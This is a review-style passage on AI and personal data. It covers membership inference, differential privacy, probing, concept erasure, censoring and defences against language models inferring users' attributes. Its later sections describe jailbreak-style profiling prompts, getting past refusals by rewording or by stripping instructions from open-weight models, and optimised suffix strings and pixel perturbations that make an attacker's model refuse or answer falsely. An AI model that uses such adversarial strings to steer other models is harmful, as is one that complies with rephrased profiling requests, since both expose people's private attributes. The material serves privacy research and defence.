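Authors, artists and news publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it can't prove a work was used, because nobody can work out how often it would wrongly indicate that a work was used. Measuring this would require training the same model repeatedly without the disputed work, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and training a large model even once is extremely expensive.

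One proposed alternative is to compare how well a model predicts a published work with how well it predicts versions that the author never published. To explain the flaw, Zhang, Das and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and was just as likely to pick "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the text of the first book better with the name Harry Potter, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. Better prediction of the published version therefore doesn't show that a model trained on the book.

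The OLMo 2 experiment shows how large this kind of error can be. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.0421 on their scale, because the model had trained on other papers. Training on a paper itself added only 0.0232. When the researchers compared 13 papers they hadn't inserted with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The collection test therefore works only when the non-members used for comparison come from the same kind of source.

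Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often mistake a record for training data when it resembles one the model was trained on. They point out that a developer accused of using sensitive data could cite these errors to discredit the evidence.

Zhang, Das and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound for showing that a model was trained on someone's data. One is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in the data before publishing them. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article where readers won't see it, and later check how well a model predicts that number compared with all other nine-digit numbers. A model that wasn't trained on the article would have at most a 1% chance of ranking the real number in the top 1%. A watermark, which slightly favours a random set of words throughout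 a text, works on the same principle. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

All three help publishers more than patients, who can't hide random strings in their hospital records. But an insurer or employer might act on a guess that is right 79% of the time, because they don't need proof that would satisfy a court.

### Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training bounds how much one person's data can change a model, which limits how well any membership attack can work. The usual method caps each record's effect on every model update and adds random noise. At ε = 1, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of members, less than the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues identified in a model without this protection.

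Knolle and colleagues found that patients' AUCs fell as the models' level of protection increased. At ε = 1, however, some patients' AUCs were higher than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered each record separately, so protection was weaker for the many patients who had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues therefore recommend a guarantee for each patient. Having hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own data doesn't help, because these attacks target the finished model.

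Researchers disagree about how much this protection reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite studies in which models with strong guarantees lost very little, but they think some trade-off is probably inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both could be true if the average loss is small but the loss for a few people is large. If a model has to memorise unusual records to diagnose similar patients well, limiting memorisation will hurt the patients who most need the privacy. The warfarin simulations also showed that private training can harm patients, though that dataset was small.

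*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a study of medical imaging, describes the choice of ε as a matter of policy. Researchers can measure the accuracy and the risk of attack at each value, but they can't decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to lower that risk. Few hospitals have had to choose so far. Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

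Hospitals can restrict access to their models or test them before release. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) proposes a test that takes little compute, which divides a model's loss on new records by its loss on training records. This ratio closely tracks the overall success of LiRA, an attack that infers whether a given record was in the training data. But the ratio is an average, so even when it looks reassuring, an attacker could still correctly infer almost every time that a few particular patients were in the data.

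## Can developers find and remove what a model has learned?

A developer can also look inside a model before releasing it. The outputs of a model that predicts length of stay may reveal nothing about ethnicity, while its representations contain enough information to infer it. The standard way to check is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the model's representations.

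### How probing works

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used probes to test what language models' representations contain about a user, in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026). They had 8,011 chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and another 26,521 with 1,220 people in India and the United States. All of these people had reported facts about themselves, such as their age, sex and education. The procedure has four steps:

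1. Freeze the model, so that it learns nothing new during the test.
2. Run labelled examples through the model and save its representations. Neplenbroek and colleagues saved the numbers that two open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, produced at every layer for the last token of each conversation.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from these numbers. They used linear probes, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.
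4. Test the probe on new examples, and compare its score with a baseline and a control.

In some of the later layers, the probes generally did slightly better than random guessing and than always naming the most common group. For Gemma on the larger collection, most scores stayed below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and small groups count as much as large ones. So the representations contained some information about the user after a single conversation, but not much.

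The control tests whether a probe succeeds by memorising labels rather than by finding the attribute in the model's representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training a second probe on random labels. Suppose a developer has many posts by each of 500 writers and wants to know whether a model's representations contain the writers' religion. The developer flips a coin for each writer and trains a probe to predict the result. The posts contain no information about the coin flips, so the probe can do better than chance on a writer's other posts only by recognising the writer and remembering the result.

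Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 85% on religion and 80% on coin flips has a selectivity of five points, and is probably memorising writers. If it scores 52% on coin flips instead, the representation must contain something related to religion. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, which have more capacity to memorise. Neplenbroek and colleagues guarded against memorisation by testing their probes only on people whose conversations were not in the probes' training data.

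### What a probe cannot show

A probe's score also depends on how much the input reveals about the attribute. No representation can contain more information about an attribute than its input, so a high score may mean only that the text contained many clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore recommends comparing each probe with a classifier that gets only simple features of the input. Garg applied this test to four well-known studies of language models, one of which had concluded that models represent their users' demographics. The test supported some of the studies' claims, but the input text largely explained others.

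This matters a great deal to researchers studying what a model computes, but less for privacy. A company that shares representations instead of text still exposes its users if the representations preserve clues to sensitive attributes.

A successful probe shows that an attribute can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked models for advice at the end of each conversation, for example on what salary to request. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Conversation topic predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. Sharma, for example, removed age and sex from X-ray representations and checked whether the diagnoses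 got worse.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since a stronger probe might succeed. Nobody can probe for an attribute that they have no labels for or did not think of. A hospital that wants to know whether its model can detect patients' religion has to find out the religion of some patients first. Song and Shmatikov's face classifiers were trained on one race and still separated four, so the list of attributes to check can't be limited to those that vary in the training data.

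### Why deleting the column fails

Removing the sensitive column before training can still leave predictions biased because the other columns correlate with it, as Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They call this approach "fairness through blindness". Song and Shmatikov's medical records, for example, contained no age information, but a second model could still predict patients' ages better than chance.

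*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested the same idea by adding small cultural markers, such as languages, hobbies and extracurricular activities, to résumés without names. Language models then identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. The gender score was 0.472 without any markers and almost the same with only languages added, so the models inferred gender from the hobbies and activities. The results show that deleting names is not enough to hide ethnicity or gender when such clues remain. They don't show how often real résumés contain these clues, because the researchers chose the markers themselves.

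### Training a model to hide an attribute

Censoring goes further and trains the model to keep the attribute out of its representations. It can be used in services that split a model between the user's phone and the company's server. The phone runs the first part and sends only a representation to the server, which computes the answer. The split does little for the user's privacy if that representation reveals their race.

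In adversarial censoring, three networks train together. The encoder E turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a representation. The classifier C uses the representation to predict the task label y, such as sex. The discriminator D uses it to predict the sensitive attribute s, such as race. The objective is

min over E and C, max over D: average of [ γ × log p(s | E(x)) − log p(y | E(x)) ]

The first probability comes from D and the second from C. Training adjusts D to make the first term as large as possible, which means giving a high probability to the person's true race. It adjusts E and C to make the whole expression small, either by predicting sex well, which shrinks the second term, or by changing the representation so that D predicts race poorly, which shrinks the first. γ sets how much hiding race matters compared with predicting sex, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training.

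In 2019, Song and Shmatikov tested censoring by having an attacker train a new network to recover the sensitive attribute from censored representations. They also developed a de-censoring attack, in which the attacker trains a separate, uncensored network to recognise the attribute, then trains a converter that turns censored representations into something close to that network's own. A final classifier predicts the attribute from the converted representations. The attacker needs labelled examples and a way to run them through the censored encoder.

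| Task, with accuracy before and after censoring | Attribute | Best blind guess | Inferred before censoring | Inferred after censoring | Inferred after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from a face, 90.4% → 90.2% | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Sex from a face (another collection), 98.8% → 97.9% | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene, 91.4% → 90.8% | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
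| Age from a tweet, 76.2% → 58.0% | Which of 151 users | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Mortality risk, 84.3% → 80.2% | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Identity from a face, 77.3% → 52.0% | Whether two faces share a photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | – |

On race, censoring removed nearly half of the attacker's advantage over a blind guess and barely affected performance on the task, but de-censoring restored about six points, most of what the attacker had lost. On tweets, censoring lowered the model's performance on its own task by 18 points and barely reduced the leak. Raising γ didn't help. On the faces labelled with race, stronger censoring made race easier to infer, possibly because the discriminator dominated training.

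Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't suppress overlearning, which is a little stronger than their results support. They also tried a method that limits how much information the representation keeps about the input as a whole. It cut the attacker's accuracy at inferring the type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to blind guessing, and lowered the model's accuracy on its own task by less than two points. De-censoring raised the attacker's accuracy by less than one point. With the same method, however, the accuracy of the network that identified people from their faces fell from 77.3% to 29.6%. Censoring evidently works for some combinations of task and attribute, but a developer can't assume that it will work for a new one.

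Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier ones untouched. An attacker who has the whole model can build a race or identity classifier on any layer, so the developer would have to censor the lower layers as well. When Song and Shmatikov did this at full strength on one of the face collections, accuracy at classifying sex fell by 20 to 45 points. Every method they knew of also requires the developer to name the attribute in advance and have examples of it in the training data.

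### When groups differ in the outcome

Some of the cost is unavoidable however good the method is. Zhao and Gordon proved this for predictions that are independent of group membership, meaning that the model gives a positive answer equally often in both groups. Any classifier that uses a perfectly censored representation has this property. If the true outcome occurs at rates p₀ and p₁ in the two groups, then

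error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another repay a loan early. A model whose predictions are independent of group must predict early repayment for the same share of both. If that share is 30%, the model can be right about everyone in the first group but must be wrong about at least 30% of the second. If the share is 45%, the model is wrong about at least 15% of each group. For any share, the two error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

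The theorem adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If the second group is a tenth of the population, a model that predicts 30% for everybody could have an overall error rate of 3% with all the mistakes falling on the minority, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

The bound is zero when the outcome is equally common in both groups, so it can't explain most of the accuracy lost in Song and Shmatikov's experiments, where the task and the attribute were only weakly associated. The loss there was a practical problem, perhaps because the model uses the same features to predict both. The bound matters most in fields like medicine and lending, where outcomes often differ between groups. It also measures error against the recorded outcome, which may be biased.

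### Hiding everything except the task

Censoring protects one named attribute at a time. Least-privilege learning is more ambitious and aims for a representation that contains only what the task needs. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) formally defined this idea for the first time and proved that it usually cannot be achieved.

They begin with what they call fundamental leakage, which means that anyone who learns the answer to the task also learns whatever the answer implies. In their collection of labelled face photographs, the label "attractive" was negatively correlated with "male" (−0.31), so a service that predicts attractiveness reveals something about sex even if it returns only the label. A reasonable definition of least privilege therefore requires only that the representation reveal no more than the label does.

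Even this fails if the label is never certain from the input, which is normal for subjective or noisy labels. If a representation raises the accuracy of predicting the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then according to the theorem, an attacker who knows the label can guess some attribute better by at least the same factor when also given the representation. This holds for every architecture and training method. Stadler and colleagues also showed that adding enough noise to each user's input to satisfy a local version of differential privacy would achieve least privilege, but this has the same trade-off.

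The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody cares about the leaked attribute. For example, a representation might contain only the model's yes-or-no guess about whether a person is smiling. Because the guess sometimes differs from the label, the label doesn't determine it, so the guess itself counts as a leaked attribute. More worryingly, when Stadler and colleagues trained networks on 12 labelled attributes, one at a time, at least one other attribute leaked in every task by more than the network had gained on its own task. A network trained to detect smiles, for example, made it easier to tell whether someone was white. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

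### Erasing an attribute afterwards

Developers often start from a finished model that is too expensive to retrain. Concept erasure edits the model's representations without changing its weights. Linear methods remove the directions along which the representations of two groups differ. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change that makes the average representation the same for both groups. Fitting the formula requires labelled examples, but it can then be applied to new data without labels.

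Making the average representation the same for two groups stops a linear probe from telling them apart, but a more flexible probe can still do so. Suppose one number in the representation is always 0 for women, while for men it is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so a linear probe, which adds up weighted numbers, can't separate them. A small neural network can check how far the number is from 0 and get everyone's sex right.

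In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser got an AUC of exactly 0.5. The mathematics guarantees that result, so a developer can't use it to measure the leak. On new photographs, a linear attacker got an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network got 0.86 to 0.90.

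They also ran a more realistic test on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share representations so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so hiding the tube completely would also hide much of the diagnosis, consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theorem. He and colleagues therefore designed a version of LEACE that equalises the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis.

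| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker detects a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker detects a tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear model detects a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network detects a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help (second row). A comparison with imputation would miss this, because the attack on all patients scored an AUC of only 0.804, while the diagnosis alone would give 0.886. The new version repaired most of the damage to the linear model but did not protect patients any better. An older method that other researchers had proposed for medical images made the neural-network attack within each diagnosis stronger than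 with no erasure, by 0.07 to 0.14. The evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes, and few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung.

### Erasers that resist stronger attackers

Nonlinear erasers try to remove every statistical trace of the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested existing erasers on short biographies, where the task is to predict profession and the sensitive attribute is sex, and on tweets, where the sensitive attribute is race as judged from dialect. After the best earlier methods were applied, classifiers could still predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common group. Their own method, Obliviator, edits the representations in many small steps, each reducing a measure of dependence on the attribute that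 also captures nonlinear patterns. After this editing, several kinds of nonlinear classifier were only about as accurate as that guess.

The loss of accuracy depended on both the data and the model. Erasing race reduced accuracy on sentiment more when the researchers skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not. Accuracy generally fell less with representations from newer language models than with those from BERT, which dates from 2018.

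In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) further reduced the accuracy lost when removing sex from representations. They train an encoder to compress each representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's sex. The encoder doesn't need to store sex because the decoder already has it, and a penalty discourages storing it. On BERT's representations of the biographies, attackers could then guess sex correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while a classifier still got the profession right about 74% of the time. At the same level of leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. On Llama's representations, profession accuracy with the new method was 81%, but attackers still guessed sex correctly 63% of the time.

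Simai and colleagues also prove that their method erases the attribute perfectly if three conditions hold. The decoder must rebuild the input exactly, the compressed version must be fully independent of sex, and everything else in the representation must already be unrelated to sex. Real biographies violate the last condition because men and women are not spread evenly across professions. The experiments show only that the attackers they tried did badly, and Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack suggests that other attackers may do better.

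Other methods let the developer choose how much to remove. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep only some of the representation's dimensions and match the two groups' distributions within them. The fewer dimensions they kept, the harder it became to recover the attribute, and in some settings the accuracy of probes fell nearly to chance.

### Unlearning

All these erasers edit representations that a developer hands over, and anyone who has the model itself can run it without the eraser. Unlearning instead changes the model's parameters so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers have explored unlearning to suppress attribute inference by models that read images, but the paper reports no results.

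Deleting people's records is unlikely to be enough. Most of the exposed patients in Jayaraman and Evans's hospital data were still exposed after the researchers retrained the model without them, because the model had learned the pattern from everyone else's records. The developer would have to remove the pattern, and patterns usually have other uses. If a developer stopped a chatbot from connecting Marta's symptoms with myasthenia gravis, the chatbot could no longer suggest the diagnosis to a patient who describes them and asks what might be wrong.

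## Can the inference be blocked when a model is used?

A chatbot could keep its medical knowledge and still decline to guess what illness a stranger on a knitting forum has. That is up to the company that runs the chatbot. Marta can't control which models read her posts, but she can change the posts to remove clues or to make a model that reads them behave differently.

### Refusal

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to profile people, or tell it to refuse in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. Yan and colleagues point out that these requests look harmless, so they rarely trigger the safeguards that block instructions for making a bomb. Their prompt, adapted from Staab and colleagues, begins "Let us play a guessing game". In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that providers had not trained their models to resist such prompts. Some later models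 do refuse. In the Twitter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did.

Refusals were uneven in the HearSay tests on voices. Wang and colleagues also gave six of their models a short instruction not to infer personal attributes, then measured refusals again. The table shows the refusal rates.

| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Six other models | The same six with the instruction |
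|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 63% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Accent | 54% | 16% | 0% | 14% |
| Age | 26% | 8% | 1% | 32% |
| Weight | 100% | 44% | 17% | 38% |
| Health | 20% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| Social class | 49% | 16% | 7% | 55% |
| Education | 65% | 21% | 5% | 58% |
| Income | 94% | 61% | 28% | 99.9% |

GPT-4o-Audio refused questions about health less often than questions on any other topic, although European law gives extra protection to health data and not to data about education. The instruction made all six models refuse nearly every question about income, which most models can't judge from a voice. It made no difference to questions about sex, which they usually answer correctly. The models may treat a speaker's sex as a plain detail of the recording, since most listeners can hear it too.

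Models also differed in how they followed the instruction. MERaLION refused nearly all questions about income and half of those about education, but none about health, weight or social class. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had already refused 85% of health questions and 96% of income questions before it was given the instruction, according to Wang and colleagues' table. The instruction therefore achieved less than they suggest when they present the model as a success that almost never refused beforehand.

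Refusal also leaves the ability in place, and an attacker can reword a request until the model complies. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone with their own copy can leave any instruction to refuse out of the system prompt, retrain the model on examples in which it answers, or ignore its replies and train a probe to predict the attribute from its representations. The developer can't see any of this or cut off access. Refusal is therefore a reasonable defence against a curious colleague with a chatbot account, but not against an attacker with some technical skill.

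### Removing the clues

Standard anonymisers mask names, addresses and other identifying words. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through Microsoft's Azure tool, set to remove details including locations, ages, occupations and incomes. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%, and results for age, income and place of birth were similar. Masking reduced accuracy by 19% on fairly easy cases but by only 7% on the hardest, because the hard cases had no identifying words to mask.

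A later paper by Staab, Vero and colleagues, *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), gives the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A tool that masks only one of these facts scores 50% on the usual measure because it has found half of the revealing text, but the writer's age can still be worked out from the other fact.

They therefore judge an anonymiser by whether a strong language model can still infer the attribute, and use the same idea to build one:

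1. A language model tries to infer the writer's attributes from the text and explains its reasoning.
2. A second model gets these guesses and rewrites the parts of the text that led to them, changing as little else as possible.
3. The first model tries again on the new text, without seeing the old one.
4. The process stops when the first model can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

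In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the second removed subtler clues in the phrasing. Over three rounds, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%, a clear improvement on masking, though the attacker would still be right nearly half the time. Participants in a 50-person study preferred the rewritten texts to those from other anonymisers.

The best rewriters are large commercial models, so a user has to send private text to a company to protect it. Running a smaller model locally avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the text can lose its usefulness when a small model does the rewriting. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) instead trains a small model on a large model's rewrites, so that it can act as attacker, rewriter and judge of quality.

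Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, go further and reward the small model for its own successful rewrites. The privacy part of the reward is

α × (1 − share of attributes guessed) + β × (1 − average confidence of the guesses)

where α and β add up to 1. Suppose both are 0.5 and the attacker model makes a confident guess about one of four attributes, with a confidence of 0.6. The reward is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575, and it rises to 1 if the model can't guess anything. The rest of the reward measures how well the rewrite keeps the meaning. Rewrites that lose too much meaning, or are less than half or more than twice as long as the original, get a penalty. Without a length limit, the model learned to produce nearly empty texts, which reveal nothing.

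Their model removed substantially more private information from invented Reddit comments than the procedure of Staab and colleagues did with large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Language models judged the output, so the result depends on how well they detect a loss of meaning.

### Hidden clues or induced refusal?

Yan and colleagues' system, TRACE-RPS, combines rewriting the text with a method that makes the attacker's model refuse to infer the attribute. On open models, it cut inference accuracy from around 50% to below 5%, far better than any rewriting method alone.

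The first part, TRACE, rewrites the text. It asks a model to explain step by step how it reached its guess, and picks out the words that another model weights most heavily just before answering. The rewriting model then targets those steps and words.

The second part, RPS, adds a string of characters to the end of the user's post without changing the rest. To find the string, a program replaces parts of it with random tokens and keeps any change that makes the attacker's model more likely to begin its answer with "I". It then repeats the search to make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". A person reading the post may see a meaningless ending, but the model refuses to answer.

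The researchers also tested the parts separately. The table shows accuracy on made-up comments when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

| Attacker's model | No defence | Clues hidden (TRACE) | Refusal induced (RPS) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |

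Hiding the clues removes about two-thirds of the correct answers. Inducing the model to refuse removes nearly all of them without hiding anything, so it accounts for most of the main result. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random, and Yan and colleagues calculate that such guesses would be right about 13% of the time.

The two kinds of protection fail in different circumstances. Induced refusal depends on the string staying intact. When the researchers cut a few characters from the end of texts protected only by RPS, inference accuracy on Llama 2 7B rose from 1.7% to 27.4%, although on Llama 3.1 it reached only 0.8%. Having GPT-4o clean up suspicious text first raised accuracy to 23.6% on Llama 2 and 33.9% on Llama 3.1.

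An attacker can also switch models. One string, optimised on three Llama models, kept accuracy at 7% or less on those three and on two newer ones. But finding such a string requires the probabilities that the attacker's model gives to each possible next word, and the researchers did not have these for GPT-4o or Gemini. Against those models, only the hidden clues protect users. They cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27% on the made-up comments and from 79% to 30% on a small set of real Reddit posts. These figures are a better guide than the 7% to what a user can expect, because the attacker chooses the model.

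Hiding clues also works much better for some attributes than others. It cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 74% to 7% on location, from 79% to 53% on sex and from 51% to 41% on income. Yan and colleagues say the results for sex and income show the limits of rewriting when an attribute has few possible values. But 53% on sex is about what random guessing would achieve, so there may be almost nothing left to hide, which makes income the better evidence of those limits.

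Rewriting a comment can also remove some of its meaning. One comment in the tests is by "a bloke in Montreal" who grew up wanting to be James Bond. TRACE changes this to "a person in a city" who liked famous movies, so a reader learns much less about both the man and what he was trying to say.

### Can people protect themselves?

For *Beyond PII*, 240 US adults read short invented comments, each of which let a language model infer one of eight attributes. They first had to say which attributes a model could infer. They picked the right one 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants judged all four of their comments correctly.

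The researchers then told participants which attribute was exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. The researchers also gave ChatGPT this task and tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders or more general terms.

| Rewritten by | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
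| Rescriber, with general terms | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to replace. It was built to remove explicit personal details, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. The tools also processed only 32 different comments, so their percentages are imprecise. People would probably do worse outside the study, where nobody tells them what a comment reveals.

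The rewrites often failed because they left a second clue in place. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model could still infer Munich. A participant succeeded by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, and by dropping the word "ornate".

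In a sample of 124 participants' rewrites, 60% involved paraphrasing, which worked 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, and making it more general worked 67% of the time. These rates are too high for rewrites in general, because the researchers chose the sample so that about half the rewrites were effective. They still suggest that rewording a clue is much less useful than removing it.

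### Voices and images

Changing what people say does not change how their voices sound. Voice anonymisers re-create a recording in somebody else's voice. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) tested one that combines the pitch and speech sounds of the original with the voice characteristics of a substitute speaker.

Researchers usually measure voice anonymisers by the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate at the point where they wrongly match strangers as often as they miss true matches. Random guessing gives 50%. With 30 recordings of a known speaker, an attacker who compared a new recording with their average had an equal error rate of 36.3%, and one who used only the closest match had 35.1%. But when each attacker wrongly matched only one in 10,000 strangers, the first recognised 0.2% of true matches and the second 18.8%. With 200 recordings, the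 second recognised 52.8%. The anonymiser therefore protected speakers fairly well when the attacker had a single recording, but much less well when many recordings were available.

The anonymisation did worse at hiding sex and accent. Simple classifiers trained on anonymised speech recovered both nearly perfectly, even though comparing recordings directly gave almost random results. The set-up may partly explain this, because the researchers chose substitute speakers with particular attributes. If a woman's substitute is also a woman, the anonymised voice will still sound female. A user who wants to hide their sex or accent needs a system that deliberately changes those attributes.

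*Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a method similar to RPS to photographs. The method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the chance that a model answers a private question with something like "Unknown". It then adjusts the pixels in many small steps, changing none by more than 6 of 255 brightness levels. It also penalises refusals of ordinary questions, so that image search and automatic captions keep working.

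In one study, changes to photographs reduced the share of private questions that three open models answered from 77%–94% to 14%–25%. The models still answered at least 89% of ordinary questions. Blacking out sensitive regions damaged the photographs far more visibly, and the models still answered 61% to 70% of the private questions. The study measured how often models answered, not whether they were right, since nobody knew the true attributes of the people who took the photographs. The changes also had little effect on models other than the one they were made for, and once somebody has copied a photograph, its owner can't update the protection on that copy for a newer model.

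### Hiding the answer or giving a false one

It is hard to make some models refuse. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 tends to apologise and then answer anyway, so they searched for strings that make it give a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. By that measure the user is safer, but the attacker has a false belief about the user instead of no answer.

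Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?*, argue that researchers should measure the attacker's confidence as well as accuracy. They compare each with how likely the best guess would be from the topic of the conversation alone, and take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. In this invented example, the topic alone makes it 60% likely that the writer is a man:

| Text | Accuracy | Confidence | log₂(accuracy ÷ 60%) | log₂(confidence ÷ 60%) |
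|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Clues removed | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| False clues added | 15% | 90% | −2 | 0.58 |

Only removing the clues returns the attacker to their starting point on both measures, although the false clues look like the best protection on accuracy alone.

Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite invented conversations, once to hide an attribute and once to mislead, and used Llama 3.3 as the attacker. When the models tried to hide the attribute, the attacker's accuracy and confidence both fell. When they tried to mislead, accuracy fell further, but in most cases the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. The paper sometimes mistakenly describes this as a significant increase, although the test could detect only a decrease. The confidence figures are the attacker model's own ratings, and such ratings proved unreliable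 in Lee's experiment with the exam answers.

A user may not notice that a rewrite has become false. In 11 of 12 comparisons, misleading texts scored higher than sanitised ones on a standard measure of similarity to the original. Swapping one detail changes the meaning less than making several vaguer, even if the new detail is untrue. To prevent false rewrites, some anonymisers use prompts that let the model change "my husband" to "my partner" but never to "my wife".

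Even that rule doesn't always prevent a false answer. After TRACE removed the signs that the James Bond fan was a man, the attacker's model guessed that the writer was a woman. The new text contained no false statement about his sex, but the attack required the model to guess.

A wrong guess can harm the person it describes. Paudel and colleagues give the example of a new parent whose rewritten post mentions a mid-term exam, leading a company to mistake them for a student and offer them unsuitable health or financial services. An employer or insurer could also act on a false guess, and the person might never learn the reason for the decision.

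False answers can also be weak protection. An attacker who knows that a tool reliably swaps "male" and "female" can swap the answers back, turning a guess that is right 15% of the time into one that is right 85% of the time. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh found a related problem when they rewarded their model only for making the attacker guess wrong. The model kept the revealing detail and reworded it just enough to fool the attacker it trained against, and a stronger attacker could still work out the truth. They solved this by penalising the model whenever the attacker made a confident guess, right or wrong, so that it had to delete the detail.

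Some people may still want to mislead. A dissident may be safer if the police confidently look for someone of the wrong age in the wrong city than if they are unsure and keep investigating. About a tenth of the sampled rewrites in *Beyond PII* added false or irrelevant details, so some people choose this strategy unprompted. Those writers have chosen to take the risk, whereas a user who asks a tool for anonymity hasn't agreed to a false identity.

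## Does the law treat an inferred attribute as sensitive data?

An employer may reject an applicant because a model inferred that she was Muslim, without ever having a document that states her religion. In the European Union, that inference usually gets the same legal protection as such a document. In the United States, its protection depends on the state and on what the company did with the inference.

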